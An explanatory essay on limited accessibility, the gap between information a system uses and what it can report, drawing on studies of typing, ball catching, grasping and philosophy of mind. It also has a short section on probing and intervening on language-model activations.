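# Limited accessibility in perception and action: why a system can use information it cannot report, and what that means for reading internal states

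## Information that is present, used or reportable

Limited accessibility means that a mechanism within a system uses information that the system as a whole cannot report or reason with. The system may be a person, an animal or an artificial neural network. The mechanism is a part with its own job, such as guiding a hand to a cup or choosing where a line of text should end. Psychologists and philosophers have studied limited accessibility in people for decades. It now also concerns researchers studying the inner workings of language models, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Behaviour, self-report and measurements of internal activity are evidence of different things about an internal state.

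Typing is an everyday example. Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues (2013), in *What skilled typists don't know about the QWERTY keyboard*, tested how much typists can say about the keyboard layout. In one experiment, which Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to 'let your fingers do the walking'* (2013) describes, 100 students and local residents took a short typing test and then had 80 seconds to fill in the letters on a blank keyboard. They typed an average of 72 words a minute, about six keystrokes a second, with 94% accuracy, but placed an average of 15 letters correctly on the blank keyboard.

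The typists could hardly have hit the right keys without some internal information about where the keys were. Part of the gap came from how the researchers asked, since asking about one key at a time raised accuracy from 57% to 79%, still well short of 94%. The typists also don't seem to have learned the layout explicitly and then forgotten it. Another 24 people, all skilled on the standard keyboard, learned the Dvorak layout, which puts the letters elsewhere, and could place only 17 letters once they were reasonably proficient. That result is only suggestive, because they were tested after the training and could have briefly had explicit knowledge of the layout and lost it by then.

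### Decodable, used, reportable

Information is decodable if an outside observer can recover it from a system's internal activity, whether or not the system uses it. It is used if it affects the system's behaviour, and reportable if the system can state it when asked. These properties often occur together, so it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

Imagine a wall thermostat with sensors for room temperature, outdoor temperature and humidity. Its circuit uses both temperatures to switch the boiler, so the heating starts earlier on a cold day. Its display shows only the room temperature and the humidity. The supply voltage also drifts during the day, but too little to affect the switching. An engineer who opens the case and clips a meter to the wires can read all four quantities.

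| Quantity | Decodable with the meter | Used to switch the boiler | Reportable on the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room temperature | yes | yes | yes |
| Outdoor temperature | yes | yes | no |
| Humidity | yes | no | yes |
| Supply voltage | yes | no | no |

The outdoor temperature is the example of limited accessibility. The yeses in the "decodable" column depend on the engineer's equipment. If the circuit carried the outdoor temperature in the timing of pulses and the meter showed only average voltage, the engineer would find no trace of the temperature, even though the circuit was using it to switch the boiler. So a failure to decode something is weak evidence that it is absent.

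To test decodability, the engineer works out a rule that converts voltages into degrees and checks it on days she didn't use to derive it. Even an accurate rule doesn't show whether the boiler depends on the outdoor sensor. To test that, she changes only the reading, by warming the sensor with her hand, and the boiler starts later. Watching the boiler would not be enough, because indoor and outdoor temperatures fall together on a winter night, so a boiler that follows one will seem to follow both. To test reportability, she checks the display, including its menus, since the reading may not be on the main screen.

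The same standards apply to people. An experimenter can swap a small block for a large one and measure the maximum grip aperture, which is the widest distance between thumb and index finger as the hand moves towards an object. If the aperture changes with the block, the movement uses information about size. Finding out whether the person can also state the size requires a separate test, and such tests have long been contentious. According to Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010) in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, the psychologists Shanks and St. John concluded in 1994 that nobody had yet satisfactorily shown a gap between what controls behaviour and what people can report, and proposed two criteria. The information criterion requires proof that the unreported information is what controls the behaviour. The sensitivity criterion requires that the experimenters have done all they reasonably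 could to draw the information out.

Reed and colleagues tried to meet both criteria with ball catching. When someone watches a ball heading for their eye, their angle of gaze rises throughout the flight, but more and more slowly. The ball will drop short if the angle starts to fall, and go overhead if the rise speeds up. Reed and colleagues accept the theory that catchers run forwards or backwards at whatever speed keeps the angle rising at a decreasing rate (more exactly, keeps its tangent growing steadily).

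Of 18 people who rated themselves above average at ball games, only one mentioned the angle of gaze, and he was a physics student working out the problem on the spot. Many of the others said they watched for the highest point of the flight, which a person standing under an approaching ball cannot see. This is confabulation, a sincere-sounding account of one's own processing that the processing did not cause. In another experiment, nine people caught balls while attending to their gaze and, right after each throw, chose one of seven descriptions of how its angle changed. For the catch closest to eye level, one person chose correctly. Six chose "up and then remaining constant", which is nearly right because the actual curve flattens out, and two chose a description in which the angle fell sharply at the end. People reported somewhat more when asked better questions. With partial credit, a separate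 group of 24 people who described an imagined eye-level catch in their own words averaged 0.28 out of 1, while the nine who chose a description after a real one averaged 0.53.

The information criterion has proved harder to satisfy than it looked. Brown Alumni Magazine's *How to Catch a Fly Ball* (2010) describes an intervention of the right kind. Twelve college players chased virtual balls in a headset, which let the experimenters test rival theories by sending some balls along physically impossible paths. The players' movements fitted the gaze-angle theory. But in *The predictive outfielder* (2025), Aguado and López-Moliner varied the strength of gravity and the size of the ball in virtual reality, and the paths people took fitted a model that predicts where and when the ball will land. At launch the model estimates the time remaining as 2*sr*/*gv*, where *s* is the ball's real diameter,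 *r* the rate at which the angle of gaze is changing, *g* the strength of gravity and *v* the angle the ball takes up in the visual field. The model still uses the changing angle of gaze, so if it is right, the people in the earlier experiments failed to report part of the information they used and were never asked about the rest.

### States that lead to beliefs without being beliefs

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, introduced the term "subdoxastic state" for the hidden part of such processes. A subdoxastic state is a psychological state that helps cause a belief but is not itself a belief (*doxa* is Greek for opinion). In one of Stich's examples, speakers with no training can sort new sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical ones very consistently, but cannot say how they do it. They presumably use some stored information about the grammar of their language.

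In another example, Béla Julesz showed each eye a grid of random black and white dots. When the grids were identical, people saw no depth. When Julesz shifted one patch of dots sideways in one grid, the patch seemed to float in front of the rest or sink behind it. The visual system must have registered the mismatch between the grids, since nothing else in the dots could give depth, yet the viewers could report only the depth. Stich's remaining example is a study by E. H. Hess in which men saw two nearly identical photographs of a young woman, one with her pupils enlarged. They tended to find her more attractive in that one, but most could not point to any difference between the pictures.

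According to Stich, it seems wrong to call these states beliefs because they lack two things that beliefs have. One is access to consciousness. Normal adults who believe something will generally say so if asked, provided they are paying attention and don't want to deceive. Stich treats the unconscious beliefs of psychoanalysis as beliefs to which some mechanism blocks the ordinary access. Speakers do not assent to the rules of their grammar when a linguist reads them out, but there is no need to suppose that such a mechanism is at work.

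The other feature is inferential integration. Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because almost any belief, given suitable further beliefs, can help to produce almost any other. Suppose a linguist believes that if a certain rule belongs to English grammar, then Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If she comes to believe that the rule does belong to English grammar, she will conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. She will not conclude this if the rule is merely stored in whatever mechanism she uses to understand sentences, although in a sense both premises are in her head. The stored rule leads only to a narrow range of beliefs, about what people have said and which sentences sound right. Stich calls this inferential isolation, and it comes in degrees.

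The photographs show why Stich wanted both marks. Some of Hess's subjects would probably have noticed the pupils if he had asked about them, so their state could look like an ordinary belief that had not yet come to mind. Stich thinks the question would have created a new belief, perhaps with help from the subdoxastic state, rather than uncovered an old one. His reason is that the state was isolated from the subjects' other beliefs. A man who noticed that the earlobes were also larger in the retouched picture would not have concluded that several features were enlarged, but he would have if he had believed that the pupils were larger.

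Gilbert Harman's book *Thought* (1973) contains an argument that would remove this distinction between beliefs and other states. As Stich reports it, Harman observes that people judge distance from cues such as overlapping surfaces and changes in texture. It is natural to call this inference, just as it is natural to say that a computer infers. The inference begins with the stimulation of the retina, and since the perceiver uses that stimulation in the way one uses beliefs in inference, there is some reason to say that the perceiver believes it. Harman did not discuss whether the distinction matters to psychology. Stich attributes to him the view that it matters little, because Harman extended the word "belief" to states on both sides and offered no other way to distinguish them.

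Stich accepts that inference may go that far down and regards this as a question for experiment, but he rejects the assumption that only beliefs can take part in inference. He argues that the disagreement is about more than the word "belief". If the two kinds of state behave differently, a psychologist who called all of them beliefs would have to invent a new term for the ones that people can report and reason from. The difference also creates a problem for Harman's own account. Asked what a perceiver believes when light strikes the retina, Harman could not answer that the perceiver believes something about the retina, because most perceivers know nothing about it, so he resorted to contents that may be impossible to put into words. On Stich's view, the contents are ordinary ("this dot is displaced towards the nose"), and the perceiver just does not believe them.

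This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the states are all alike, but it has less force against a psychologist who accepts the differences and doubts that they explain much. Stich claimed only that his case was plausible, and he had no explanation for why access to consciousness and inferential integration should go together, though he suspected it was no accident. Until someone explains the connection, it is safer to test for them separately, because a person might state a fact when prompted and still fail to use it when reasoning about something else.

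### What gets out of a mechanism and what gets in

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of psychology, included the same kind of isolation in his theory of how the mind is organised. His book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) proposed that perception and language comprehension depend on modules, which are specialised mechanisms that work fast and automatically. Fodor listed nine typical features of a module, including limited central accessibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains this feature as a restriction on the flow of information out of a mechanism, so that its results reach consciousness but its intermediate steps do not. A person who hears a sentence probably represents its sounds, then its words, then its syntax, but has conscious access only to its meaning.

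Informational encapsulation, another of the nine, limits the information that flows into a module. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, compares a module to a special-purpose computer with a private database. The module cannot draw on everything else the person knows. Even if you are certain that an old friend would never poke you in the eye, you will blink if the friend's finger comes close and fast enough. The Müller-Lyer illusion is an example from perception. Two lines of equal length, one with arrowheads pointing inwards and the other outwards, still look unequal after you have measured them.

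Encapsulation and limited accessibility are easy to confuse because Fodor expected to find them in the same mechanisms, but either could exist alone. A thermostat that displayed all its readings but had no connection to its owner's holiday calendar would be encapsulated and fully accessible. If it were connected to the calendar and its display were switched off, it would be inaccessible but not encapsulated.

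The difference also matters when weighing objections to Fodor. The philosopher Jesse Prinz has argued that perception is much less encapsulated than Fodor thought. Some of the evidence shows one sense influencing another, as when people who see a single flash together with two beeps report two flashes. Context also influences what people hear. When a word ending in "eel" is missing its first sound, listeners hear "wheel" if the sentence goes on to mention an axle and "peel" if it mentions an orange. These results count against a strict limit on what information can influence perception, but they don't suggest that listeners have any more access to the steps that produced "wheel" than Fodor supposed.

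### Access without a verdict on experience

Psychologists often describe information that a person cannot report as unconscious. The word covers at least two ideas, which Block (1995) set out to separate in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*. Block calls a state access-conscious if its content is poised for use as a premise in reasoning, for the rational control of action and for the rational control of speech. He took the condition on reasoning from Stich's idea of inferential promiscuity. The three conditions together are enough, but Block does not require all of them. He gives speech the least weight, to avoid ruling out chimpanzees, but grants that a report is often the best practical guide to whether a state is access-conscious.

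Stoljar, in *In Praise of Poise*, takes Block's word "poised" to mean a particular kind of disposition. Access therefore depends on what would happen if the occasion arose, so your mother's maiden name can be accessible to you on a day when nobody asks for it. Theories such as global workspace theory try to explain what puts information in this position. The word "rational" also narrows the definition. Key positions guide a typist's fingers, but that alone does not make them access-conscious, since the typist cannot also use them in planning or argument.

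Phenomenal consciousness, by contrast, is experience itself, such as what it is like to see red or to have a headache. Block thinks it can occur without access. Suppose you are deep in conversation and realise at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. In Block's description, you experienced the noise all along but had access to it only from noon. To illustrate access without experience, Block imagines a robot that computes exactly as a person does but experiences nothing. He considers such a robot conceivable, admits that this is very controversial, and says he does not know whether access without experience ever actually occurs. A critic could reply that you had no experience of the drill before noon, or that you had access to it and paid no attention. Tests of report and reasoning cannot settle that dispute, because they measure access. For the same reason,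 finding that a system can or cannot access a piece of information does not show whether the system experiences anything.

### Looking inside a neural network

An artificial neural network is a long calculation divided into stages, called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using multipliers called weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer while the network processes a particular input. In a language model, the input is text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has an activation at every layer. The last layer gives a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

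Shanks and St. John suggested that the rules of grammar might be stored in something like the weights of a network, which nobody should expect a speaker to report. A speaker's failure to state the rules would then not reveal an interesting gap between what people use and what they can report. To answer this objection, Reed and colleagues chose the angle of gaze, because people can ordinarily tell whether they are looking up or down. A fair test of a language model would likewise use information that varies with the input, as activations do and weights do not, and that the model could in principle put into words, such as the number of characters so far in a line.

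To find out whether an activation contains the character count, a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier or regression that takes the activation as input. The simplest kind estimates the count as a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. The researcher fits the weights on examples with known counts, then checks the estimates on new text. Accurate estimates show that the count can be decoded from the activation, but not that any later layer uses it. A large enough probe could do the counting itself from other information in the activation, which is one reason to keep probes small. A probe may also pick up a related variable instead, such as the number of words in the line.

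To test whether a network uses a piece of information, a researcher intervenes by changing the activation at some layer, then lets the remaining layers run and compares the output with what the network produces without the change. The researcher may copy in the activation from a different text or add a chosen list of numbers to the existing one. If adding numbers that raise the probe's estimate of the count also makes the model end the line sooner, the model probably uses the count. The test needs a comparison with random changes of the same size, because a large enough change in any direction will disturb the output.

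To test whether the count is reportable, the researcher asks the model for it. Behaviour and report are usually easier to tell apart in people than in language models. A typist can type with their fingers and answer questions aloud, but a language model does both in text. It outputs tokens both when it breaks a line in the right place and when it answers a question about the line's length, so the researcher has to tell behaviour from report by the task the model was given.

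## How the hand opens before it reaches an object

When someone reaches for a small object, the thumb and index finger move apart until the gap is several centimetres wider than the object, then close on it. The movement takes about half a second. The widest gap, called the maximum grip aperture, occurs before the fingers touch anything, so it can show what visual information the movement uses.

Paulignan, Jeannerod and colleagues (1991), in *Selective perturbation of visual input during prehension movements*, timed each stage. Five adults reached for upright cylinders, or dowels, that stood 35 cm from the hand. One was 1.5 cm in diameter and the other 6 cm. A camera recorded the positions of small infrared lights on the arm and on the nails of the thumb and index finger 200 times a second. These are the average times from the start of the movement when people reached for the same dowel ten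 times in a row:

| Event | 1.5 cm dowel | 6 cm dowel |
|---|---|---|
| Hand travels fastest | 183 ms | 189 ms |
| Fingers separate fastest | 195 ms | 188 ms |
| Hand brakes hardest | 284 ms | 296 ms |
| Opening peaks | 319 ms, at 92 mm | 385 ms, at 125 mm |
| Fingers touch the dowel | 549 ms | 556 ms |

The hand started with finger and thumb touching and reached about 1.2 metres per second in the first third of the movement. It then braked sharply and spent roughly the last half approaching slowly. The gap between finger and thumb was widest during this slow approach, 58% of the way through the movement for the small dowel and 69% for the large one. The thumb travelled in a nearly straight line, while the index finger swung out around the dowel. The fingers' paths varied between reaches, mostly in the first half, but converged before contact, so the fingers landed on nearly the same spots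 each time.

Opening the hand wider than the object leaves room for error and lets each finger meet the surface almost head-on. Smeets and Brenner (1998), in *A new view on grasping*, note that a finger sliding in at a shallow angle could miss the object, knock it over or slip on contact. According to Smeets and Brenner (2018), in *The control of the reach-to-grasp movement*, some people start opening the hand as soon as it moves, while others keep finger and thumb together for the first half of the reach.

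### Why it took film to describe the movement

Fukui and Inui (2013), in *How Vision Affects Kinematic Properties of Pantomimed Prehension Movements*, credit the French neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod with the first systematic description of grasping, in 1981. Jeannerod's high-speed films of reaches showed the fingers gradually opening wider than the object and then closing, with a wider maximum opening for larger objects. The fingers were widest in the second half of the movement, at about the moment when the arm was slowing fastest. In a 1984 paper, Jeannerod placed this maximum 60 to 80% of the way through the movement, and Fukui and Inui give the usual range as 60 to 70%.

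Jeannerod also found that the shape of the arm's speed curve stayed the same when the object's size changed. He concluded that one visual channel guides the arm and another shapes the grip, which other researchers have since disputed. These early studies were small and covered a narrow range of movement times. Jakobson and Goodale (1991), in *Factors affecting higher-order movement planning*, tested 15 people, a sample they describe as much larger than Jeannerod's, and varied object size and distance together. They confirmed that the hand begins to close about two-thirds of the way through the movement. But in their data, larger objects also changed the arm's movement, and greater distances widened the grip.

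The peak is hard to see because the hand moves quickly. Hyzer (1997), in *Role of the eye in high-speed motion analysis*, puts the temporal resolution of the human eye at about a tenth of a second. In the dowel experiment, the fingers took about 170 to 230 ms to close from their widest point to contact, or roughly two of those intervals.

When people pick up an object to move it, they also generally keep their gaze near the place where a finger will land until just before contact, as Smeets and Brenner report in their 2018 chapter. The hand therefore spends most of the reach away from the centre of vision. A person can always see the peak by reaching slowly and watching the hand, but these two facts together explain how someone could pick things up for a lifetime without noticing it.

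### Size and sight

Across the 35 studies that Smeets and Brenner reviewed in 1998, the hand's peak opening grew by an average of 0.82 cm for each extra centimetre of object. The figure is fairly consistent between laboratories. The main outlier, 1.7 cm, may be so high because the paper gave the radius of its dowels instead of the diameter. The researchers stood by the published dimensions but no longer had the dowels to check.

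A slope below 1 means that the spare room shrinks as objects get larger. In the dowel experiment, the peak exceeded the diameter by 77 mm for the small dowel and 65 mm for the large one. The actual spare room was probably smaller, because lights on the fingernails are further apart than the pads of the fingers. Smeets and Brenner estimate that marker placement can add up to 30 mm to a measured grip. It adds about the same amount for every object, so it affects the slope much less.

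The slope also depends on the object's shape. Verheij, Brenner and Smeets (2012) surveyed the literature in *Grasping Kinematics from the Perspective of the Individual Digits* and found that the peak rises more steeply with size for blocks than for cylinders. Individual experiments can depart from that pattern. Jakobson and Goodale recorded average peaks of 93, 98 and 112 mm for blocks 2, 3 and 5 cm wide, a slope of only about 0.63.

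The timing of the peak is less regular. In the 1998 review it came at about 60% of the movement for the smallest objects and 1.8 percentage points later for each extra centimetre. Studies disagree partly because they define the start of a movement differently. If an 800 ms reach peaks at 480 ms, the peak is at 60%, but a detector that misses the first 50 ms will put it at 57%. People can also change the timing. When Paulignan and colleagues presented the two dowels in an unpredictable order, participants moved about 50 ms faster and the opening peaked at nearly the same moment for both, because the fingers separated faster on the way to the large one.

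People still adjust their grip to an object's size when they reach in the dark. In one part of Jakobson and Goodale's study, the room lights went out as the hand left its starting position, so people made about 85% of the movement in the dark. They opened their hands wider than when the lights stayed on, to an average of 105 mm instead of 97 mm, but the difference in grip between large and small blocks was just as great. They dropped the block in only 2% of trials, compared with 1% with the lights on.

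People might have opened their hands the extra 8 mm because they expected darkness and planned a larger margin, or because they planned the usual grip and then couldn't see to narrow it. Jakobson and Goodale brought back eight of the participants and mixed lit and dark trials at random. This time people opened their hands about equally wide in both, and about as wide as they had when they knew darkness was coming. If the extra opening came only from being unable to see to narrow the grip, it should have disappeared whenever the lights stayed on. So the participants seem to have set the margin in advance, based on whether they could count on being able to see.

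People can still adjust the opening as they move. In a study described in Smeets and Brenner's 2018 chapter, Volcic and Domini subtly altered what people saw of their own hand. Once the grip had reached the size of the object, any further opening looked larger or smaller than it was. People compensated by opening their hand less or more, but only when they could see the gap between their finger and the object's surface.

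### Changing the object during the reach

Comparing reaches for different objects doesn't show whether new information about size can still change the grip once the hand is moving. Jeannerod reported a preliminary test of this in 1981, and Paulignan and colleagues later designed their main experiment to answer the question.

The experiment used two translucent dowels, a thin one inside a thick one. Lights under the table could make either glow, and participants had to grasp whichever was lit. In 80 of 100 trials, the same dowel stayed lit throughout. In the other 20, the light switched from one dowel to the other as the hand left its starting position, so in the dim room the object seemed to change size instantly.

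When the small dowel became large, the fingers at first opened to about 98 mm at 294 ms, close to the normal peak for the small dowel. The earliest consistent sign of a correction came about 330 ms after the start, when the fingers stopped closing and began to separate again. They reached a second peak of about 122 mm at 475 ms. Three of the five participants showed two clear peaks, and the other two showed only a bend in the curve. The whole movement took about 175 ms longer than an ordinary reach for the small dowel, though the increase ranged from 74 to 255 ms across participants. The arm kept to its usual timing for roughly the first 300 ms, then spent extra time near the object while the grip adjusted.

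The opposite change was easier because a hand open wide enough for a 6 cm dowel can grasp a 1.5 cm one by closing further. The hand's opening therefore had only one peak, followed by a longer closing phase. The movement took about 85 ms longer according to the paper's text, or about 97 ms longer based on its average movement times.

Paulignan and colleagues contrasted the 330 ms delay with their earlier finding that people begin to correct for a change in an object's position within about 100 ms. They inferred from the difference that separate mechanisms control the grip and the arm, and suggested that the brain takes longer to work out an object's size. Smeets and Brenner interpreted the delay differently in 2018. In this experiment the light moved to another object and no object changed size, so people had to abandon one planned grasp and prepare a new one. When experimenters have changed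 the size of a real target, the fingers have responded after roughly 100 ms. If Smeets and Brenner are right, 330 ms is the time it takes to replace a plan, and the grip can use new information about size much sooner.

### Do people know how far their hand opens?

The participants were looking at the dowels and blocks, so they could presumably have said how big they were. The effect of size on grip is therefore not by itself an example of limited accessibility, at least in healthy people. But participants may be unable to report that their fingers open well past the size of the object, at what point in the reach this happens, or that their fingers open further in the dark. It is fair to ask them about this because people can ordinarily tell roughly how far apart their fingers are. Reed and colleagues had the same kind of reason for asking ball catchers about their gaze.

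The first systematic account of the peak was Jeannerod's, which came from film in 1981. That late date is some evidence that people do not notice the peak, since someone would probably have described it earlier if it were obvious. But people have little reason to describe how they pick things up, and someone who has never mentioned the peak may still be able to report it when asked. This evidence is therefore weaker than that from the typists, who were asked to fill in a blank keyboard and could not.

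Jakobson and Goodale write that nothing suggests people choose the wider grip consciously or voluntarily. Nothing in their data does, but they measured only movements, and a participant who deliberately opened her hand wider in the dark would have produced the same recordings.

People can use the information in a grasp when they see it from outside. In *Visual information gleaned by observing grasping movement* (2010), researchers reduced films of reaching hands to a few moving points of light and left out the object. Viewers could judge the missing object's size from the points, and did so better when they saw the movement from the actor's own viewpoint. This makes it more plausible that people overlook the hand's opening in daily life because they are attending to something else. The evidence is not conclusive, because the viewers had nothing to do but watch, and they were judging the object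 rather than the width of the grip.

Mime offers another indirect test, since someone who knows how far the hand opens should be able to act it out. Fukui and Inui had seven students grasp cylinders 4, 6 and 9 cm across, and then mime the same grasps three seconds after the cylinder had disappeared from view. The peak opening was smaller in the mimed grasps than in the real ones, except with the 9 cm cylinder, for which the hand was already near its limit. People may not know what their hands normally do, but the mimed opening could also be smaller because there was nothing to bump into or because the hand felt nothing at the end of the movement.

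Miming a grasp may also draw on more than what people know. With the 4 and 6 cm cylinders, the students opened their hands wider when they mimed without sight than when they could see, even though neither condition had an object to hit. It seems unlikely that they all decided to act out an extra safety margin. Some of the processes that shape real grasps probably shaped the mimed ones too. If so, an accurate mime would not prove that the person could report the peak.

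A direct test would have participants adjust two marks on a screen right after each grasp to show how far apart their fingers had been at their widest. Comparing lit and dark reaches for the same block, where the real opening differs by about 8 mm, would be more informative than comparing blocks of different sizes, because anyone could guess that a bigger block needs a bigger grip. The experimenters would also need to check that the same people can detect an 8 mm difference between two finger gaps when the hand is still. If they could, but their answers after a grasp did not differ between lit and dark reaches, that would be good evidence that they could not report how far the hand had opened.

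## What grip aperture reveals about the internal representation

The hand opens wider for larger objects, and Jeannerod inferred from this that the brain represents an object's size and sets the grip from it. In his theory of two visual channels, the arm's channel uses the object's location, and the grip's channel uses its size and shape. Smeets, van der Kooij and Brenner (2019) describe and reject this account in *A review of grasping as the movements of digits in space*. In 1993 Hoff and Arbib turned the theory into a working model, in which the peak grip opening is 4.55 cm plus 0.75 times the object's diameter. This rule, which matches people's behaviour because Hoff and Arbib designed it to, gives about 7.6 cm for a 4 cm object and 9.1 cm for a 6 cm one.

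If the grip changes with an object's size, the movement must use some information that changes with size, but that information need not be a measurement of size. The positions of the object's two edges would be enough. An observer could decode the size by subtracting one position from the other, even if nothing in the brain ever did the subtraction.

Jeannerod's division is also hard to apply to objects that are not round. Rotating a brick by 90 degrees may require a much wider grip, although its size and location stay the same. Jeannerod originally assigned orientation to the channel that moves the arm, but here it changes how far the fingers must open.

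### Two contact points instead of a size

Smeets and Brenner proposed in 1998 that grasping is pointing with two digits at once. In their account, the brain picks a suitable contact point on each side of the object and sends the thumb to one and the finger to the other. It never computes the object's size. The proposal does not explain how the brain picks the points.

To predict how wide the hand opens, Smeets and Brenner assumed that each digit moves as smoothly as it can, with the least jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Models of ordinary pointing assume that the finger arrives with no speed and no acceleration. Smeets and Brenner instead assumed that each digit is still decelerating when it touches the object, which makes it swing outwards and meet the surface nearly at a right angle. Their approach parameter, *a*, is the deceleration at contact multiplied by the square of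 the movement time, so it is a length. In a reach lasting 0.55 seconds, an *a* of 150 cm means that each digit is decelerating at about 5 metres per second squared when it touches.

Let *t* run from 0 at the start of the movement to 1 at contact, and let *D* be the distance between the contact points. Measured sideways from the middle of the object, the finger travels from 0 to *D*/2. Its position, speed and acceleration at the two ends give six conditions, and these fix the smoothest path:

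*x*(*t*) = (*D*/2)(10*t*³ − 15*t*⁴ + 6*t*⁵) + (*a*/2)*t*³(1 − *t*)²

The thumb makes the mirror image of this movement, so the gap between the digits is twice as large:

*A*(*t*) = *D*(10*t*³ − 15*t*⁴ + 6*t*⁵) + *at*³(1 − *t*)²

The part with *D* rises steadily from zero to the width of the object. The part with *a* is zero at the start and at contact, and provides the extra opening in between. The gap is widest when its rate of change is zero, at *t* = (3*a* + 30*D*)/(5*a* + 30*D*). Some examples:

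| *D* | *a* | Peak opening | Time of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cm | 150 cm | 8.1 cm | 65.5% of the movement |
| 6 cm | 150 cm | 9.7 cm | 67.7% |
| 4 cm | 200 cm | 9.8 cm | 64.3% |

Widening the object by 2 cm raises the peak by 1.58 cm, a slope of 0.79. The slope is below 1 because the peak comes before the digits have finished moving apart to the object's width. At the peak, the expression that multiplies *D* has reached only 0.77 for the 4 cm object and 0.81 for the 6 cm one. The peak is higher and later for a larger object, and higher and earlier for a larger *a*, which the model uses for movements that need more accuracy.

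Smeets and Brenner chose five values of *a* to cover the range of openings that other researchers had measured, but did not adjust anything to match the slope. The model's average slope was 0.81, compared with 0.82 in the published experiments. It also predicted that the peak for a vanishingly small object would come at 61% of the movement, compared with 60% in the data. Hoff and Arbib had to build the slope into their model explicitly, so this is a success for the idea of two contact points.

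The distance to the object does not appear in *A*(*t*), and the point midway between the digits moves the same way whatever the object's size. The arm and the grip therefore look independent, which was Jeannerod's evidence for separate arm and grip channels, but the model has neither channel. Smeets and Brenner took this as a warning about their own theory too. They claimed only that the paths of the finger and thumb are easier to understand than the arm and the grip, not that the brain controls those paths.

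In people, grip opening is only approximately independent of distance. In Jakobson and Goodale's experiment, moving the object from 20 to 40 cm away widened the peak opening by 5 mm, as much as making a small block 1 cm wider. Jeannerod's original theory and the simple two-digit model both predict that distance has no effect, so this result does not favour either.

### Training one digit at a time

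Better evidence comes from changing what each digit has learned. Prisms in front of the eyes make everything appear shifted to one side. People who reach while looking through them miss at first, then adapt, and miss in the opposite direction when the prisms come off.

Smeets and colleagues regard a 2017 experiment by Schot and others as the most direct support for their theory. Participants alternately tapped the left side of a cube with the thumb and the right side with the index finger. Prisms shifted the view one way for the thumb and the other way for the finger, so the two digits adapted in opposite directions. The training involved no grasping and never misled participants about the cube's size.

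The experimenters then took the prisms away and asked participants to grasp the cube. Participants who had learned to aim the finger further right and the thumb further left opened the hand much wider than before. After the opposite training, participants began the reach by closing the hand instead of opening it. A mechanism that set the grip from the cube's perceived size would not be expected to produce either change.

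Someone who thinks the brain uses size could reply that the training changed where people felt their digits to be. A mechanism that compared the felt gap between the digits with a target gap would then make the same errors. This is possible, but such a mechanism would need to track each digit's position to calculate the felt gap, so it would already contain much of what Smeets and Brenner proposed.

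When people repeatedly grasp objects that feel larger or smaller than they look, they gradually change how far they open the hand. Smeets and colleagues report that this change is specific to the place where people learned it, just as prism adaptation of a single pointing movement is specific to the arm's posture. A channel that dealt only with object size and hand shape should have applied the change everywhere.

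In another experiment, participants reached for a ball that sometimes rotated during the movement. Their digits followed the turning surface for about 50 ms, then returned almost to the grip they would have used without the rotation. Rotation does not change a ball's size or position, so a system that tracked only those properties would not have adjusted the grip. We would expect this adjustment if the brain had picked two points on the ball and briefly followed them.

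Volcic and Domini's experiment with altered views of the hand supports the same conclusion. Participants corrected their thumb and finger equally when they could see both throughout the reach, but corrected the thumb much more strongly when the object partly hid the finger. If the brain were correcting only the gap between the digits, we would not expect it to rely on one more than the other.

The digits are not completely independent, however. One group of researchers built an object whose left and right sides could slide in or out separately just after the hand started moving. In two of the four conditions, moving the contact point for one digit also changed how the other digit moved. The researchers doubted that the anatomy of the hand caused this, because a mechanical link between the digits should have had an effect in every condition or in none. They rejected the two-digit theory and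 concluded that people control reaching and grasping as separate components, but they also gave up Jeannerod's claim that each component uses its own kind of information.

Smeets and colleagues reply that the effect appeared only when the analysis combined five measures of the movement, and that it was much weaker than the coupling between arm and grip in Paulignan and colleagues' experiments. This is a fair defence of the general approach, but it means giving up the strict independence that made the 1998 model simple. Supporters of the two-channel model have made a similar concession by allowing the channels to influence each other.

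The answer may also depend on the task. Smeets and colleagues accept that the size-based description suits mimed grasping better. With no surface to touch, a person does not need to bring each digit in from the side and can match the gap between their digits to the size they see. So a person can use size to mime a grasp even if real grasps use contact points.

### Does the grip obey Weber's law?

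Other researchers have studied the representation by measuring how much grip aperture varies. Under Weber's law, the smallest difference people can notice is a fixed proportion of what they are judging. For visual size it is about 6%, or 1.2 mm for a 20 mm object and 4.2 mm for a 70 mm one. People's estimates of size should therefore vary more for larger objects.

In *Visual coding for action violates fundamental psychophysical principles*, Ganel, Chajut and Algom (2008) measured how much each person's peak grip aperture varied over repeated grasps of the same object. The variability was about the same for small and large objects. But when participants matched a line on a screen to the object, or showed its size with finger and thumb, their responses varied more for larger objects, as Weber's law predicts. Ganel and colleagues concluded that the brain computes size differently for perception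 and for action, and uses absolute measurements for action.

Smeets and Brenner, in *Grasping Weber's law* (2008), offered an explanation that does not require a special representation of size. Weber's law applies to quantities that start from a true zero, such as length and weight. Position has no true zero, so judgements of position need not get worse as an object gets larger. They estimated that people see a contact point to within about 1.8 mm and place their digits to within about 2.5 mm. Variances add, so the grip should vary by √(1.8² + 2.5²), or 3.1 mm, whatever the size of the object. When people show an object's size with their fingers, the 6% error in judging size replaces the 1.8 mm error, and the total rises from 2.8 mm for a 20 mm object to 4.9 mm for a 70 mm one. These figures fit the data well.

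Smeets and Brenner also argue that a person's judgement of a line's length can disagree with their judgement of where its ends are, without the person noticing. If the grip uses contact points, a question about an object's width is about something the hand does not use. A difference between the answer and the grip might then come from the choice of question and be weak evidence about access.

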